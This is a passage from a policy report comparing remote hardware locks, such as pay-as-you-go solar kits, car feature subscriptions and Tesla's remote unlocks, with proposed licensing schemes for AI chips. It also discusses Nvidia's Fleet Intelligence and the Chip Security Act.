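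Reminders do not explain the result, because Fenix sent the same text messages to every borrower. Fear of repossession does not explain it either, because the contract allowed Fenix to repossess the device in all three groups, and Fenix did so in fewer than 5% of defaults.

Even with the lock, the loans lost money. In the working paper, which put the gain in annual return at 38 points, the average monthly return was −3.7% on secured loans and −6.9% on unsecured ones. The researchers had asked Fenix to lend more than usual and to accept riskier customers. Fenix's earlier school-fee loans, made under its normal rules, had returned 5.1% a month. A lock could improve repayment, but Fenix still had to choose its borrowers carefully. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports a later experiment in which a refundable deposit also improved repayment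 and profit, without changing borrowers' incentives once they had the loan.

Customers were also less willing to take a loan secured by a lock. Of those the researchers reached, 44% took the secured loan and 51% took the unsecured one. A similar effect could work against an AI chip regulator, because buyers who expected to be refused a license would be the most likely to look for chips without a lock.

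### Dark houses

The median secured borrower's system was locked for 50 of the first 200 days. Households probably chose some of those locked days, since they can skip payment when they can do without power. Gertler and colleagues found no sign that the loans damaged households' finances, and school enrollment rose from 88% to 91% for a typical family offered one. But they also show in a mathematical model that a more effective lock can leave customers worse off overall. It leads more of those who can pay to do so, but it also does more harm to those who cannot.

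*Remote Lockouts*, by CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, describes Harima, a customer in eastern Uganda whose lights went off after she missed a payment. Her neighbors could see that she had no money, and she felt ashamed. She had understood the terms, and the seller had given her a few extra days. In a 2017 survey of 1,327 people in Uganda, 63% were more interested in buying solar power after researchers explained pay-as-you-go. The figure fell to 40% when respondents heard about the lock.

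Some respondents said that cutting off the lights was self-defeating because they would have to borrow or buy kerosene, which would make it harder to resume payments. Others distinguished solar power from prepaid grid electricity, which somebody else has to deliver. A solar system is already in the house and its power cannot be used elsewhere, much like the dormant accelerators in Intel's processors.

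CGAP also quotes Daniel Goldfarb, who ran a firm that analyzed lending risk in the industry and had seen no data showing that lockouts significantly affected payment. The Uganda experiment has since provided such data. It did not test CGAP's suspicion that locks are unsuitable for devices that borrowers use to earn the money for their loan payments, such as motorcycle taxis or irrigation pumps.

Advisor Perspectives' *Tesla-Backed Startup Made Cheap Power a Debt Burden for the World's Poorest* (2022) describes harder cases. A couple in Tanzania fell behind on payments of about $5 a month after a drought, and the seller shut off their system remotely. After a few nights, the seller let them pay for two days at a time. They were still paying seven years after signing up. The article also cites a study in which 43% of pay-as-you-go customers had cut back on food during the pandemic to keep their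 service.

According to Singapore Management University (SMU), many customers do not know they are paying too little until the seller comes to repossess the equipment.

A seller can easily be lenient, because it can grant a free day by issuing another code. Power Africa's *Supporting Customer Practices* (2023) suggested free days for customers in good standing during the pandemic, and emergency credit for those in difficulty. The industry has also had a consumer protection code since 2018. According to GOGLA's *Consumer Protection Baseline* (2025), the code has six principles and 37 indicators, which companies can use to assess themselves or have a ratings agency check. GOGLA only encourages companies to sign up, so the code offers the least protection to the customers who need it most, those whose sellers have not signed up.

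### When the seller goes out of business

Several sellers have failed. Mobisol, a Berlin company, filed for insolvency in 2019, and the French energy group Engie later bought it, according to pv magazine's *The growing pains of PayGo solar*. SolarNow's Kenyan business went into liquidation in May 2025, as Launch Base Africa's *Shell and USAID-backed SolarNow forced into liquidation* (2025) reported. Neither article says what happened to customers' devices, though SMU says that bankruptcies in the industry have left poor families without electricity.

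A device that the customer has fully paid for and unlocked should be unaffected. One that is still locked keeps working until its prepaid days run out, and then needs a code that perhaps nobody is issuing. The household still has a working panel, battery and lamps, but can't use them without the code. Customers of KOKO, a Kenyan cooking-fuel company that shut down in 2026, instead lost the fuel itself. TechCabal's *After KOKO’s shutdown, what happens to its 1.5 million customers?* (2026) describes a trader who fell back on a small gas cylinder and charcoal.

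Whoever takes over a failed solar company has a financial reason to keep issuing codes, because customers who get no codes will stop paying what they owe. To issue them, the new owner needs each device's secret key, starting code and latest code number. OpenPAYGO requires a standard file format for the keys and starting codes, which should make a handover easier than under a closed system. A seller could also leave a copy of this data with a third party, who could unlock every device if the seller closed.

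A successor to an AI chip regulator would need much less, because under Petrie's 2024 design a single private key could sign licenses for every chip. Anyone who stole that key could also sign those licenses.

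## Car features rented, unlocked and removed after sale

Carmakers have charged customers to use hardware already installed in cars they had bought, whereas a pay-as-you-go solar system unlocks permanently after the last installment. Many drivers objected to these charges. BMW stopped renting out heated seats in 2023, and a New York ban on such subscriptions takes effect in February 2027. Tesla has also changed cars' capabilities after sale, giving some owners extra range during a hurricane and removing driver-assistance features from another owner's car.

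### How a car unlocks a feature

A carmaker that sells features this way builds the hardware into the car and restricts it with software. The owner buys the feature from the carmaker's online store or a dashboard menu, and the carmaker then changes the car's settings wirelessly. Mercedes-Benz owners can buy faster acceleration without going to a dealership, according to InsideEVs.

Access to a paid car feature may last for a month, a year or the life of the car. BMW turned off the seat heating of drivers who failed to pay, according to CarSifu's *BMW stops charging monthly fee to activate seat heating after outcry* (2023). The penalty was mild because the rest of the car worked normally. Similarly, an Intel processor without a paid accelerator was still a complete processor. Losing all use of an AI chip when its license expired would be a harsher penalty, closer to having a car that would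 not start.

### BMW's heated seats

BMW began selling heated-seat subscriptions in South Korea in July 2022, after more than four years of promoting small payments for car features, according to *BMW jumps into microtransactions* (Morris, 2022). They cost up to $18 a month, depending on the country. Australian owners of the X1, a small SUV, could pay A$29 for a month, A$289 for a year, A$419 for three years or A$589 for the life of the car, according to CarAdvice's *BMW heated seat subscription service ending overseas, Australian plans unclear*.

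The plan was also meant to simplify manufacturing. The Drive reported that about 90% of BMWs already sold with seat heaters, so fitting them to every car would let the factory build one version instead of two. BMW would install about ten extra heaters for every 100 cars. If all ten owners later paid the Australian price for a permanent unlock, the revenue would average only A$59 for each car built, so much of the benefit would have had to come from simpler production.

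In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's board member for sales and marketing, said the company had stopped offering seat heating by subscription (Alaniz, 2023, *BMW Heated Seat Subscription Is Dead Due To Low Acceptance Rate*). Customers would get heated seats from the factory or not at all. Nota said people felt they had paid double, "which was actually not true, but perception is reality" (ArenaEV, *BMW drops heated seats subscription amid backlash*). The change applied at least to Europe, and BMW's plans for Australia were unclear at the time.

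Drivers who subscribed paid twice for part of the hardware if BMW had raised the price of every car slightly to cover the unused heaters, but not if it recovered that cost only from people who used the heaters. A buyer could not tell from the price list which it had done. The buyer of an AI chip would know that any license renewal fee was a second payment, because the purchase price would normally cover all of the chip's capacity.

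A commenter on ArenaEV's article claimed, without giving evidence, that a hacker had already unlocked BMW's subscription features. In Australia, bypassing the lock could have saved a driver at most A$589.

### Faster acceleration and more horsepower

In November 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced a $1,200 annual charge for faster acceleration in its EQE and EQS electric cars, which started at $84,900 and $104,400. Fortune (2022) reported that the upgrade required no new parts, improved performance by 20% to 24% and cut the 0 to 60 mph time by 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. Motor Authority reported that it raised the motor's output in one version of the EQS from 355 to 435 horsepower.

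The following year, Mercedes halved the annual price for the EQE, cut it by a quarter for the EQS, and added monthly and permanent options. It could do this without losing money on parts because the hardware was in the cars regardless of the price.

Volkswagen applied the idea to a cheaper car. In August 2025 Auto Express reported that British owners of the electric ID.3 had to pay extra to get its full 228 horsepower instead of 201. Owners had discussed the charge on a British forum a year earlier, according to T3's *VW is charging a subscription to give this EV extra power*. Volkswagen compared it to choosing a more expensive version of a car, except that the customer could decide later, according to Telematics Wire's *Pay monthly subscription to unlock extra power in Volkswagen ID.3 EV* (2025). Customers resisted the charge, but Rogelberg (2025), in *Car buyers have to pay extra to unlock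 horsepower on Volkswagen vehicles*, expected subscriptions for car features to spread anyway.

The Drive noted that the ID.3's registration listed 228 horsepower even if the owner had not paid for it, which could raise the cost of insurance. A government writing export rules for AI chips would similarly have to decide whether to count a chip with half its capacity locked as full-speed or half-speed. If the lock might fail, the cautious choice would be to count all of the capacity, but owners would then get little credit for accepting the lock.

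Each carmaker also sold a permanent unlock. The table includes Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free driving service, for comparison.

| Feature | Monthly price | Permanent price | Month in which monthly payments overtake the permanent price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BMW heated seats (Australia) | A$29 | A$589 | 21st |
| Mercedes EQE acceleration (US) | $60 | $1,950 | 33rd |
| Mercedes EQS acceleration (US) | $90 | $2,950 | 33rd |
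| Volkswagen ID.3 power (UK) | £16.50 | £649 | 40th |
| Ford BlueCruise (US) | $49.99 | $2,495 | 50th |

A driver who planned to use a feature for five years would have paid less for the permanent version in every case. Monthly payment suited people who wanted heated seats for one winter or were not sure they would use the extra power. Unlike buyers of the permanent version, they had to keep renewing and so depended on the carmaker for as long as they wanted the feature.

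### Fees for hardware and fees for services

BMW stopped charging for heated seats but kept its paid software services, such as driving and parking assistance, according to Engadget's *BMW's terrible heated seats subscription didn't even make it*. Drivers had also long paid for satellite radio and roadside assistance. General Motors reported $2 billion in revenue from software subscriptions in 2021 and expected as much as $25 billion a year by 2030, according to Greene's *Highway Robbery?* (2026).

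The $2 billion shows that many drivers will pay for services, but it doesn't measure how many of them would refuse to pay the same fee for a seat heater. The forecast is weaker evidence because the company made it itself, in 2021.

A recurring fee is easier to justify when the seller has recurring costs. A radio company has to keep broadcasting and a roadside service has to send a truck, whereas a seat heater costs the carmaker nothing after it leaves the factory. Driver assistance falls in between, because it uses cameras and other sensors already in the car, but the carmaker may keep improving the software.

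An AI chip would resemble the seat heater, because it could run for years without any help from the regulator. The regulator would have to keep paying for inspections and owner checks, but these would mainly protect people other than the chip's owner. Owners would probably object less if general taxes covered these costs than if the government charged for each license renewal.

### State laws against renting built-in hardware

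Several US states have turned this distinction into law or have considered doing so.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bars carmakers from offering subscriptions after the sale for features already installed | In force since January 1, 2024 |
| Arizona | Bars carmakers from selling such subscriptions directly to drivers | Enacted in 2024 |
| New York | Bars carmakers and dealers from offering them | Signed November 23, 2026; takes effect in February 2027 |
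| New Jersey | Would bar carmakers and dealers from offering them | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| New Hampshire | Would have barred carmakers and dealers from requiring them | Died by mid-March 2026 |
| Massachusetts | Would bar dealers from offering them, with larger fines | Introduced in January 2025 |
| North Carolina | Would give dealers a share of the revenue | Proposed |

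The California DMV's *Changes to Motor Vehicle Franchise Laws* (2024) gives the start date of California's law, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2410* (2024) changed Arizona's. The New Jersey entry comes from BillTrack50's *NJ S568* (2026), and the New Hampshire entry from Citizens Count's *Ban subscription fees for installed vehicle features* (2026).

New York's first bill to bar subscription fees for some built-in car features passed both houses in June 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December, according to Open States' *S 5708* (2025). The state senate passed a new version 57 to 3 in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Her office gave the start date as February 27, 2027, but the law takes effect 90 days after signing, which is February 21, according to *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026).

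The law bars carmakers and dealers from offering a subscription for a feature if the hardware was in the car when the customer bought or leased it and the feature would work after activation without continuing cost or support. It exempts satellite radio, navigation updates, software-dependent driver assistance and services that need a data network to keep working.

These exemptions are broad. Hochul's office named hands-free driving as one of the law's targets, but the law appears to exempt it, as Padeanu pointed out in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has*. Roland Rust, a business professor at the University of Maryland, said that many fees might escape the law because most car subscriptions are based on software (Hooke 2026, *NYS law restricts subscription fees for built-in car features*). A carmaker might even argue that a seat heater needed a data network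 because its license required a monthly online check, though the check would exist only to collect the fee.

One-time charges also seem to remain legal. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a subscription as a service with a recurring payment, so a carmaker could still sell a car with its heated seats switched off and charge once to turn them on. The bill covers only "convenience or safety" functions, and a court might not count extra horsepower as either.

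The penalty is at most $250 per point of sale for each violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If the state counted each car once, a carmaker charging $18 a month would earn back the largest possible penalty in 14 months. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect consumers from hidden car subscription service fees* (2025) proposes fines of up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 after that. It also closes one loophole by stating that routine software maintenance does not count as a continuing expense.

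These laws reflect dealers' financial interests as well as consumer anger. When a carmaker sells an upgrade over the air, the local dealer earns nothing, and California's new-car dealers sponsored that state's bill. They argued that carmakers might deliberately limit cars in order to sell the missing functions later. The carmakers' main trade association replied that subscriptions let drivers change their minds and could make cars cheaper to produce, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Motor vehicle manufacturers, distributors, and dealers* (2023). Both effects are possible under the theory of deliberately reduced products.

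Arizona's law shows the dealers' interest most clearly. Greene groups it with the Massachusetts bill as a restrictive measure, but the Arizona Legislature's *Factories; competition or unfair discrimination prohibited; definitions* allows a carmaker to sell the same subscriptions through its dealers. Drivers there can therefore still face a monthly fee for hardware in their cars, as long as a dealer is involved in selling the subscription.

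None of these laws would stop a government from licensing AI chips, since they cover cars and recurring payments. But they show that legislators may sympathize with owners who resent needing ongoing permission to use something they bought. Chip makers and cloud companies could make the same complaint to Congress, with much larger lobbying budgets than car owners have.

### Batteries sold with part of their capacity locked

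Until 2017, Tesla sold some Model S and Model X cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries that its software limited to 60 or 70. Buyers paid less for the shorter range and could pay later to unlock the remaining capacity through their Tesla accounts (Korosec, 2017, *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars’ Battery Life During Irma*).

Buyers knew about this lock and how to remove it, and the price reflected the lock. They had little to appeal, because they had received the range they paid for.

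### Extra range for a hurricane

In September 2017 a Tesla owner in Florida asked the company to unlock the rest of the car's battery before Hurricane Irma arrived. Tesla told Electrek (2017) that the owner lived in a mandatory evacuation zone and needed about 30 more miles of range. Tesla agreed, then unlocked every Florida-registered Model S 60 and Model X 60 that had the larger battery. *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma* (Morris, 2017) reported that cars limited to 70 kilowatt-hours also got the extra range.

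In 2017, Tesla temporarily unlocked extra battery capacity for owners fleeing hurricanes. Most owners found out when they started their cars. One told Electrek that a full charge gave almost 40 more miles than usual and that the car's software now showed a "75" badge. The unlock raised the range from 210 miles to 249, and Tesla planned to end it on September 16, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Unlocks Extra Battery Capacity For Owners Fleeing Hurricanes* (2017).

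Tesla made all of these decisions itself. Owners did not have to apply or prove they were in danger, and had no say in when the extra range ended. The gesture helped people and required little of Tesla, but it still drew criticism, which Korosec considered misplaced. Many more people also learned from it that a carmaker could sell a car with more battery capacity than the driver was allowed to use.

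A regulator of AI chips could make a similar exception if, for example, a disaster cut off a region's license servers. Under Petrie's design, the regulator would have to issue the extra licenses in advance or find a way to deliver them, whereas IBM's customers can activate their emergency allowance themselves.

Tesla also chose which cars to include by their state of registration. This was quick, but such a rule would miss a visitor's car from Georgia and include a Florida-registered car parked in Ohio. A regulator that extended licenses according to a chip's registered address would make the same kind of error. Smuggled chips would probably still have a registered address in an approved country, so they could get the extension too.

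### Driver assistance removed from a resold car

Two years later, Tesla removed features from a car it no longer owned. The car was a 2017 Model S that Tesla had taken back under California's lemon law because of a yellow border on the screen. Tesla sold it to a dealer at auction on November 15, 2019. The window sticker listed two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, which together cost $8,000.

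Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* reports that Tesla checked the car remotely on November 18 and marked both packages for removal. A software update in December removed them. The disclosure statement Tesla gave the dealer had not mentioned this. A customer bought the car from the dealer on December 20.

Accounts differ on whether the packages were still there at that point. Jalopnik first reported that they disappeared when the customer updated the software. The dealer then said that they had disappeared earlier, after he and the customer agreed on the sale, and that both had assumed it was a glitch that the next update would fix. Either way, the customer had agreed to buy a car that appeared to include the packages.

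When the customer complained, Tesla's support staff said an audit had found the car "incorrectly configured". They told him he had not paid for Full Self-Driving and offered to sell it to him. But a Tesla sales adviser, asked about a different used car, said the company would not remove the package from a car that already had it.

The customer had no formal way to appeal to an outside body. He argued with Tesla and then took the story to the press. Tesla restored the features within a week of Jalopnik's report, according to The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020). According to Futurism, the customer wrote on a forum that a Tesla representative had apologized and blamed a "miscommunication".

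The dealer described a second case: Tesla removed a high-performance package from a relative's Model X 60 days after the purchase. Tesla again said the owner had never paid for it, although the dealer had photographs and video of the car with the package. Jalopnik also found complaints from other owners on Tesla message boards. These reports suggest the first case was not unique, but they do not show how often Tesla removed features or how often it was right to.

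Tesla may have had a legitimate reason for its audit, since cars can receive features by mistake. The problem was that it trusted its own purchase records over the window sticker and removed features before asking anyone. It also stood to gain, because the customer might have paid for them again. A regulator would not have that motive, but its records could also be wrong, especially after a chip had changed hands several times.

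The owner of an AI chip could object to a mistake of this kind before the current license expired, but the Tesla dispute lasted about two months. A chip with a 30-day license would have stopped working halfway through the dispute, and one with the license in Petrie's 2024 example would have stopped in little more than a week.

The regulator could issue temporary licenses while it considered an appeal. Owners with no right to their chips would then appeal to gain time, so the regulator would need a firm deadline for its decisions. If a record didn't match but there was no evidence of smuggling, the regulator could also keep renewing the license while it asked the owner for documents.

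### Whether a right belongs to the car or the customer

A used-car buyer needs to know which features will still work after the sale. Volkswagen ties its permanent power upgrade to the car, so the next owner keeps it. Mercedes also sells its permanent upgrade for the life of the vehicle. A seller can therefore ask more for a car with either upgrade, as they could for one with a better engine.

Subscriptions are less helpful to the seller. California's dealers complained that a used car's price might not include some of its hardware, because the next owner would have to pay again to use it. The carmakers' association argued that banning subscriptions would also hurt used-car buyers, because subscriptions let a second owner add a feature the first did not want, without replacing any parts.

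The Tesla buyer's window sticker presented the driver-assistance packages as part of the car, but Tesla's staff looked for a payment in his purchase history, which had none because he had bought the car from a dealer. A test drive would not have settled the matter, because the car's condition and Tesla's records disagreed, and only Tesla could have told him before the sale which it would follow.

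If permission to run an AI chip stayed with the approved owner when the chip was sold, as Cisco's pooled licenses stay with the seller, honest buyers of used chips would need to know before paying whether the regulator would let them run the chips. The regulator could approve the buyer and the transfer together, and record the new owner before the old one shipped the chip.

A license already on a chip would transfer with it when the chip is sold. In Petrie's 2024 design, the license is tied to the chip, not its owner, so a buyer could use the remaining allowance without the regulator's approval. The seller could also hand over any unused license files for that chip, which gives a regulator another reason to prevent owners from hoarding licenses.

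## When buyers accept capacity behind a license

BMW drivers objected to a monthly charge for heated seats already in their cars, but IBM's customers have rented the spare processors inside their own mainframes under the same time limits since at least 2012. The harshness of the penalty does not explain the difference, because a locked solar kit can leave a household without light, which is worse than losing a seat heater, yet households take these kits by the million.

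| Scheme | Buyer | What the license controls | Who can refuse renewal | What happens without a license | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel On Demand | Server owners | Accelerators and other extras | Nobody, because paid activations are permanent | The extras stay off | Absent from the next generation of chips |
| IBM temporary capacity | Large organizations | Spare processors | IBM | Spare processors switch off and the rest keep running | Same time limits in 2012 and 2025 |
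| Nvidia virtual GPU software | Companies with virtual desktops or AI servers | GPU use in virtual machines | Nvidia, but with a delay of up to three years if the customer runs the server | The GPU slows after 20 minutes and AI work stops after a day | Still on sale, after at least three changes to the lapse rules |
| Engineering software | Engineering companies | A whole program | The vendor, once the license file expires | Many programs stop within about two hours | Still in wide use |
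| Windows volume licensing | Large organizations | The operating system | In practice the customer, whose own host renews | Reminders, originally a lockout | Microsoft dropped the lockout in 2008 |
| Cisco Smart Licensing | Network operators | Router and switch features | Cisco | Most hardware keeps working | Cisco ended most check-ins in 2020 |
| Pay-as-you-go solar | Households without grid power | The whole system | The seller, until the last installment | Power stops | 5.11 million kits in 2025 |
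| BMW heated seats | Car owners | Seat heaters | BMW | The heaters switch off | BMW ended the subscription in 2023 |
| Offline licensing (proposed) | AI data centers | The whole chip | A regulator | The chip stops or keeps about 1% of its performance | Untested |

### Price, ownership and spare capacity

A lower entry price helped Tesla sell cars with partly locked batteries. Volkswagen's customers resisted when the company similarly restricted the ID.3. A discount probably works only if buyers believe it is real, and BMW's customers felt they were paying twice.

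IBM's customers also have a paid-for base that never lapses. A customer who loses an On/Off record keeps at least half of the machine's capacity. But BMW's drivers had a larger base, since everything except the heating kept working, while solar customers have none. Solar customers may accept the lock because they are still buying the system and the lock ends when the payments do. People seem to accept a lock more readily on a whole product they are still paying for than on a small part of one they think they own.

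IBM's Flexible Capacity is an exception to this pattern because its customers let capacity they own depend on a temporary record. In return, they avoid buying full capacity for a second site.

Renting also makes sense for capacity beyond a customer's normal needs. A bank can predict that its mainframe will be very busy a few days a year. Intel's accelerators were extra capacity too, but many customers did not know whether their software would ever use them.

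### Local renewal and mild penalties

Customers can renew Windows and most engineering licenses from a server on their own premises, which protects them from a failure at the vendor. A local server is essential for organizations whose security rules forbid outside connections, but it can be a burden for others. Cisco provided its local server free, but customers still had to pay to run it. Many IBM customers don't need a local server because IBM renews their On/Off records automatically.

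Companies keep buying engineering software even though many of these programs stop within an hour or two of losing their license server. In return, their engineers can share a small pool of licenses. The Vista lockout gave Microsoft's customers no comparable benefit, so Microsoft's retreat from it doesn't necessarily mean that buyers will accept only mild penalties.

A mild penalty also did not make Cisco's scheme popular. Most Cisco hardware kept working without a valid license, but customers disliked the administrative work.

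### Clear terms and few alternatives

Tesla's battery buyers knew about the lock before they paid, but the man who bought a used Model S learned only afterwards that Tesla did not recognize the car's driver-assistance features. Clear terms prevent such disputes but can also reduce sales. Ugandans surveyed about pay-as-you-go solar were less interested once they heard about the lock. Drivers objected to BMW's prices even though the company published them.

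Buyers with few alternatives tolerate terms they might otherwise refuse. A bank whose software runs only on IBM mainframes cannot easily leave, while a company that disliked Intel On Demand could buy from AMD. Solar customers have alternatives, such as kerosene or a kit sold for cash, but many cannot pay for a kit upfront.

Most of the schemes that lasted either gave buyers something they could not otherwise afford, such as credit, emergency capacity or a shared pool, or were hard for buyers to leave. Cisco fits this pattern least well, because customers liked its shared pool but resented the check-ins. The other conditions affected how much buyers complained, but none of them saved BMW's subscription. The pattern is drawn from the same few cases it explains, so they cannot be used to test it.

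### Limits of the evidence

Little data is available on the schemes that failed. Intel published no activation figures, and BMW's explanation covered how customers felt but not how many had subscribed.

Vendors also tended to change several things at once. Microsoft removed the Vista lockout in the same update that made activation harder to avoid, and Cisco dropped registration and most check-ins together. Intel On Demand's failure has several possible causes, and nobody has separated their effects.

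Only the solar lock has been tested in a randomized experiment, which was designed mainly to measure repayment. The lock deterred about one in seven people who would otherwise have borrowed. But everyone in the experiment had already bought and paid off a solar system with a lock, so the sample excluded people who had refused one from the start. New buyers may be more reluctant.

### What the buyer of an AI chip would accept

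Under offline licensing, an AI company would pay full price for a chip it needed almost all the time, and would have no permanently licensed capacity to fall back on. A regulator could offer clear terms and allow local license servers, although a local server would delay the effect of refusing a license. But a mild penalty would let unapproved owners keep computing, so the regulator could not offer one without giving up that control.

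The buyer would also have to consider the risk of being cut off. Suppose a chip can do 100 units of work a year for five years, and the buyer expects a 10% chance at the start of each year of losing the license for good. The expected total is

100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 369

instead of 500. If a rival chip cost the same and needed no license, it would be the better purchase as long as it did more than about 74 units a year. If the buyer put the risk at 2%, the expected total would be 471, and the rival would have to do about 94.

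The buyer's decision depends on its own estimate of the risk that the license will change, and a foreign buyer has reason to think that risk is high. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee to the government. The administration then began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. A license that depended on the same government could change just as quickly.

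### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

China reacted to the idea of such controls before any law required them. On July 31, 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. It said American experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). The regulator also pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025).

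The following week Nvidia published a fuller answer in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip that had a backdoor for officials and turned out to have serious security flaws. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the user controls.

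The Clipper comparison only partly fits an offline license. Petrie's chip would not give the regulator access to the owner's data, and someone who stole the regulator's signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to stop them. But anyone who could prevent the regulator from issuing licenses could eventually stop every chip that depended on it, the kind of single point of failure Nvidia warned about. The parking-brake objection applies fully, because the license is meant to let someone other than the owner decide whether the chip runs.

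Nvidia's own virtual GPU software stops AI work after a day without a license. This is acceptable by the company's standard, presumably because customers choose to install the software.

### An optional tool becomes a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers and check them for tampering. The tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

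On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now describes the tool as a way to combat smuggling and says it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the wider set of compliance measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

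Nvidia's location verification tool gives only a rough location. CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building. Voltgrid also reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for locating and checking GPUs and has not said that it can switch them off, so the new requirement does not contradict its position on kill switches. But the requirement weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between optional software and imposed controls, because a tool that was optional at launch became a condition of doing business for non-US neoclouds within a year. Given this precedent, a buyer might doubt a promise that a license would only ever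 be used against smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators planned to add the act and two other measures to the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China's government called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

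On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders needed only his approval to include them in the defense bill. The bill had not become law as of December 4, although Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

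The act would not create an operating license. Rehman notes that the House committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require diversion checks on exported chips. Company attestations are one of the options, according to Newsroom America.

The Senate bill went further. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a provision that would have the department spend up to a year studying additional mechanisms, including tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is being used for. The department could then require some of them within two years. If the provision survives in the final text, it could lead to the tamper-resistant hardware that an operating license would need.

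The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new security vulnerabilities in American chips and in the systems of allied countries that rely on them. An operating license would carry a greater risk, because a flaw in it could stop a chip as well as reveal its location.

### Access as the inducement

Advocates reply that these controls could give buyers access to chips that governments would otherwise forbid. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks could let American companies export more. Without the checks, it says, export officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and more approvals, which lead to more smuggling. Petrie's argument for operating licenses is similar, and it fits the commercial pattern because the license would give buyers something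 they could not otherwise have.

Some buyers already face this choice. Commerce Department rules issued in November 2026 require export licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers there now face another layer of compliance. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if promising to use it helped win approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

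His answer is good evidence that access can persuade a company to accept monitoring, but weaker evidence that a company would accept an operating license, because a free tool that reports a chip's location is a much smaller burden than a lock that can stop the chip. Rudometkin also sells the equipment, so his customers would bear most of the risk.

Scarcity gives the seller further leverage. Nvidia reportedly requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign providers to earn at least 51% of their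 revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the objection that this "will definitely hurt business". It is not yet clear how many providers have complied, or whether they would continue to if chips became easier to get.

The inducement looks much weaker in China. In January 2026 the Chinese government let three of the country's largest technology companies buy the H200 while still trying to encourage domestic chip development, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. But in July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Faisal writes that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there by December.

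The H200 case shows that permission to buy does not guarantee sales, though it did not test operating licenses, since it concerned permission to export and the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Chinese companies also have domestic alternatives. Chinese makers supplied 41% of the country's AI accelerator server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). And after the H20 episode, the Chinese government might well forbid companies to buy a chip whose license Washington could openly refuse to renew, even if the companies wanted it.

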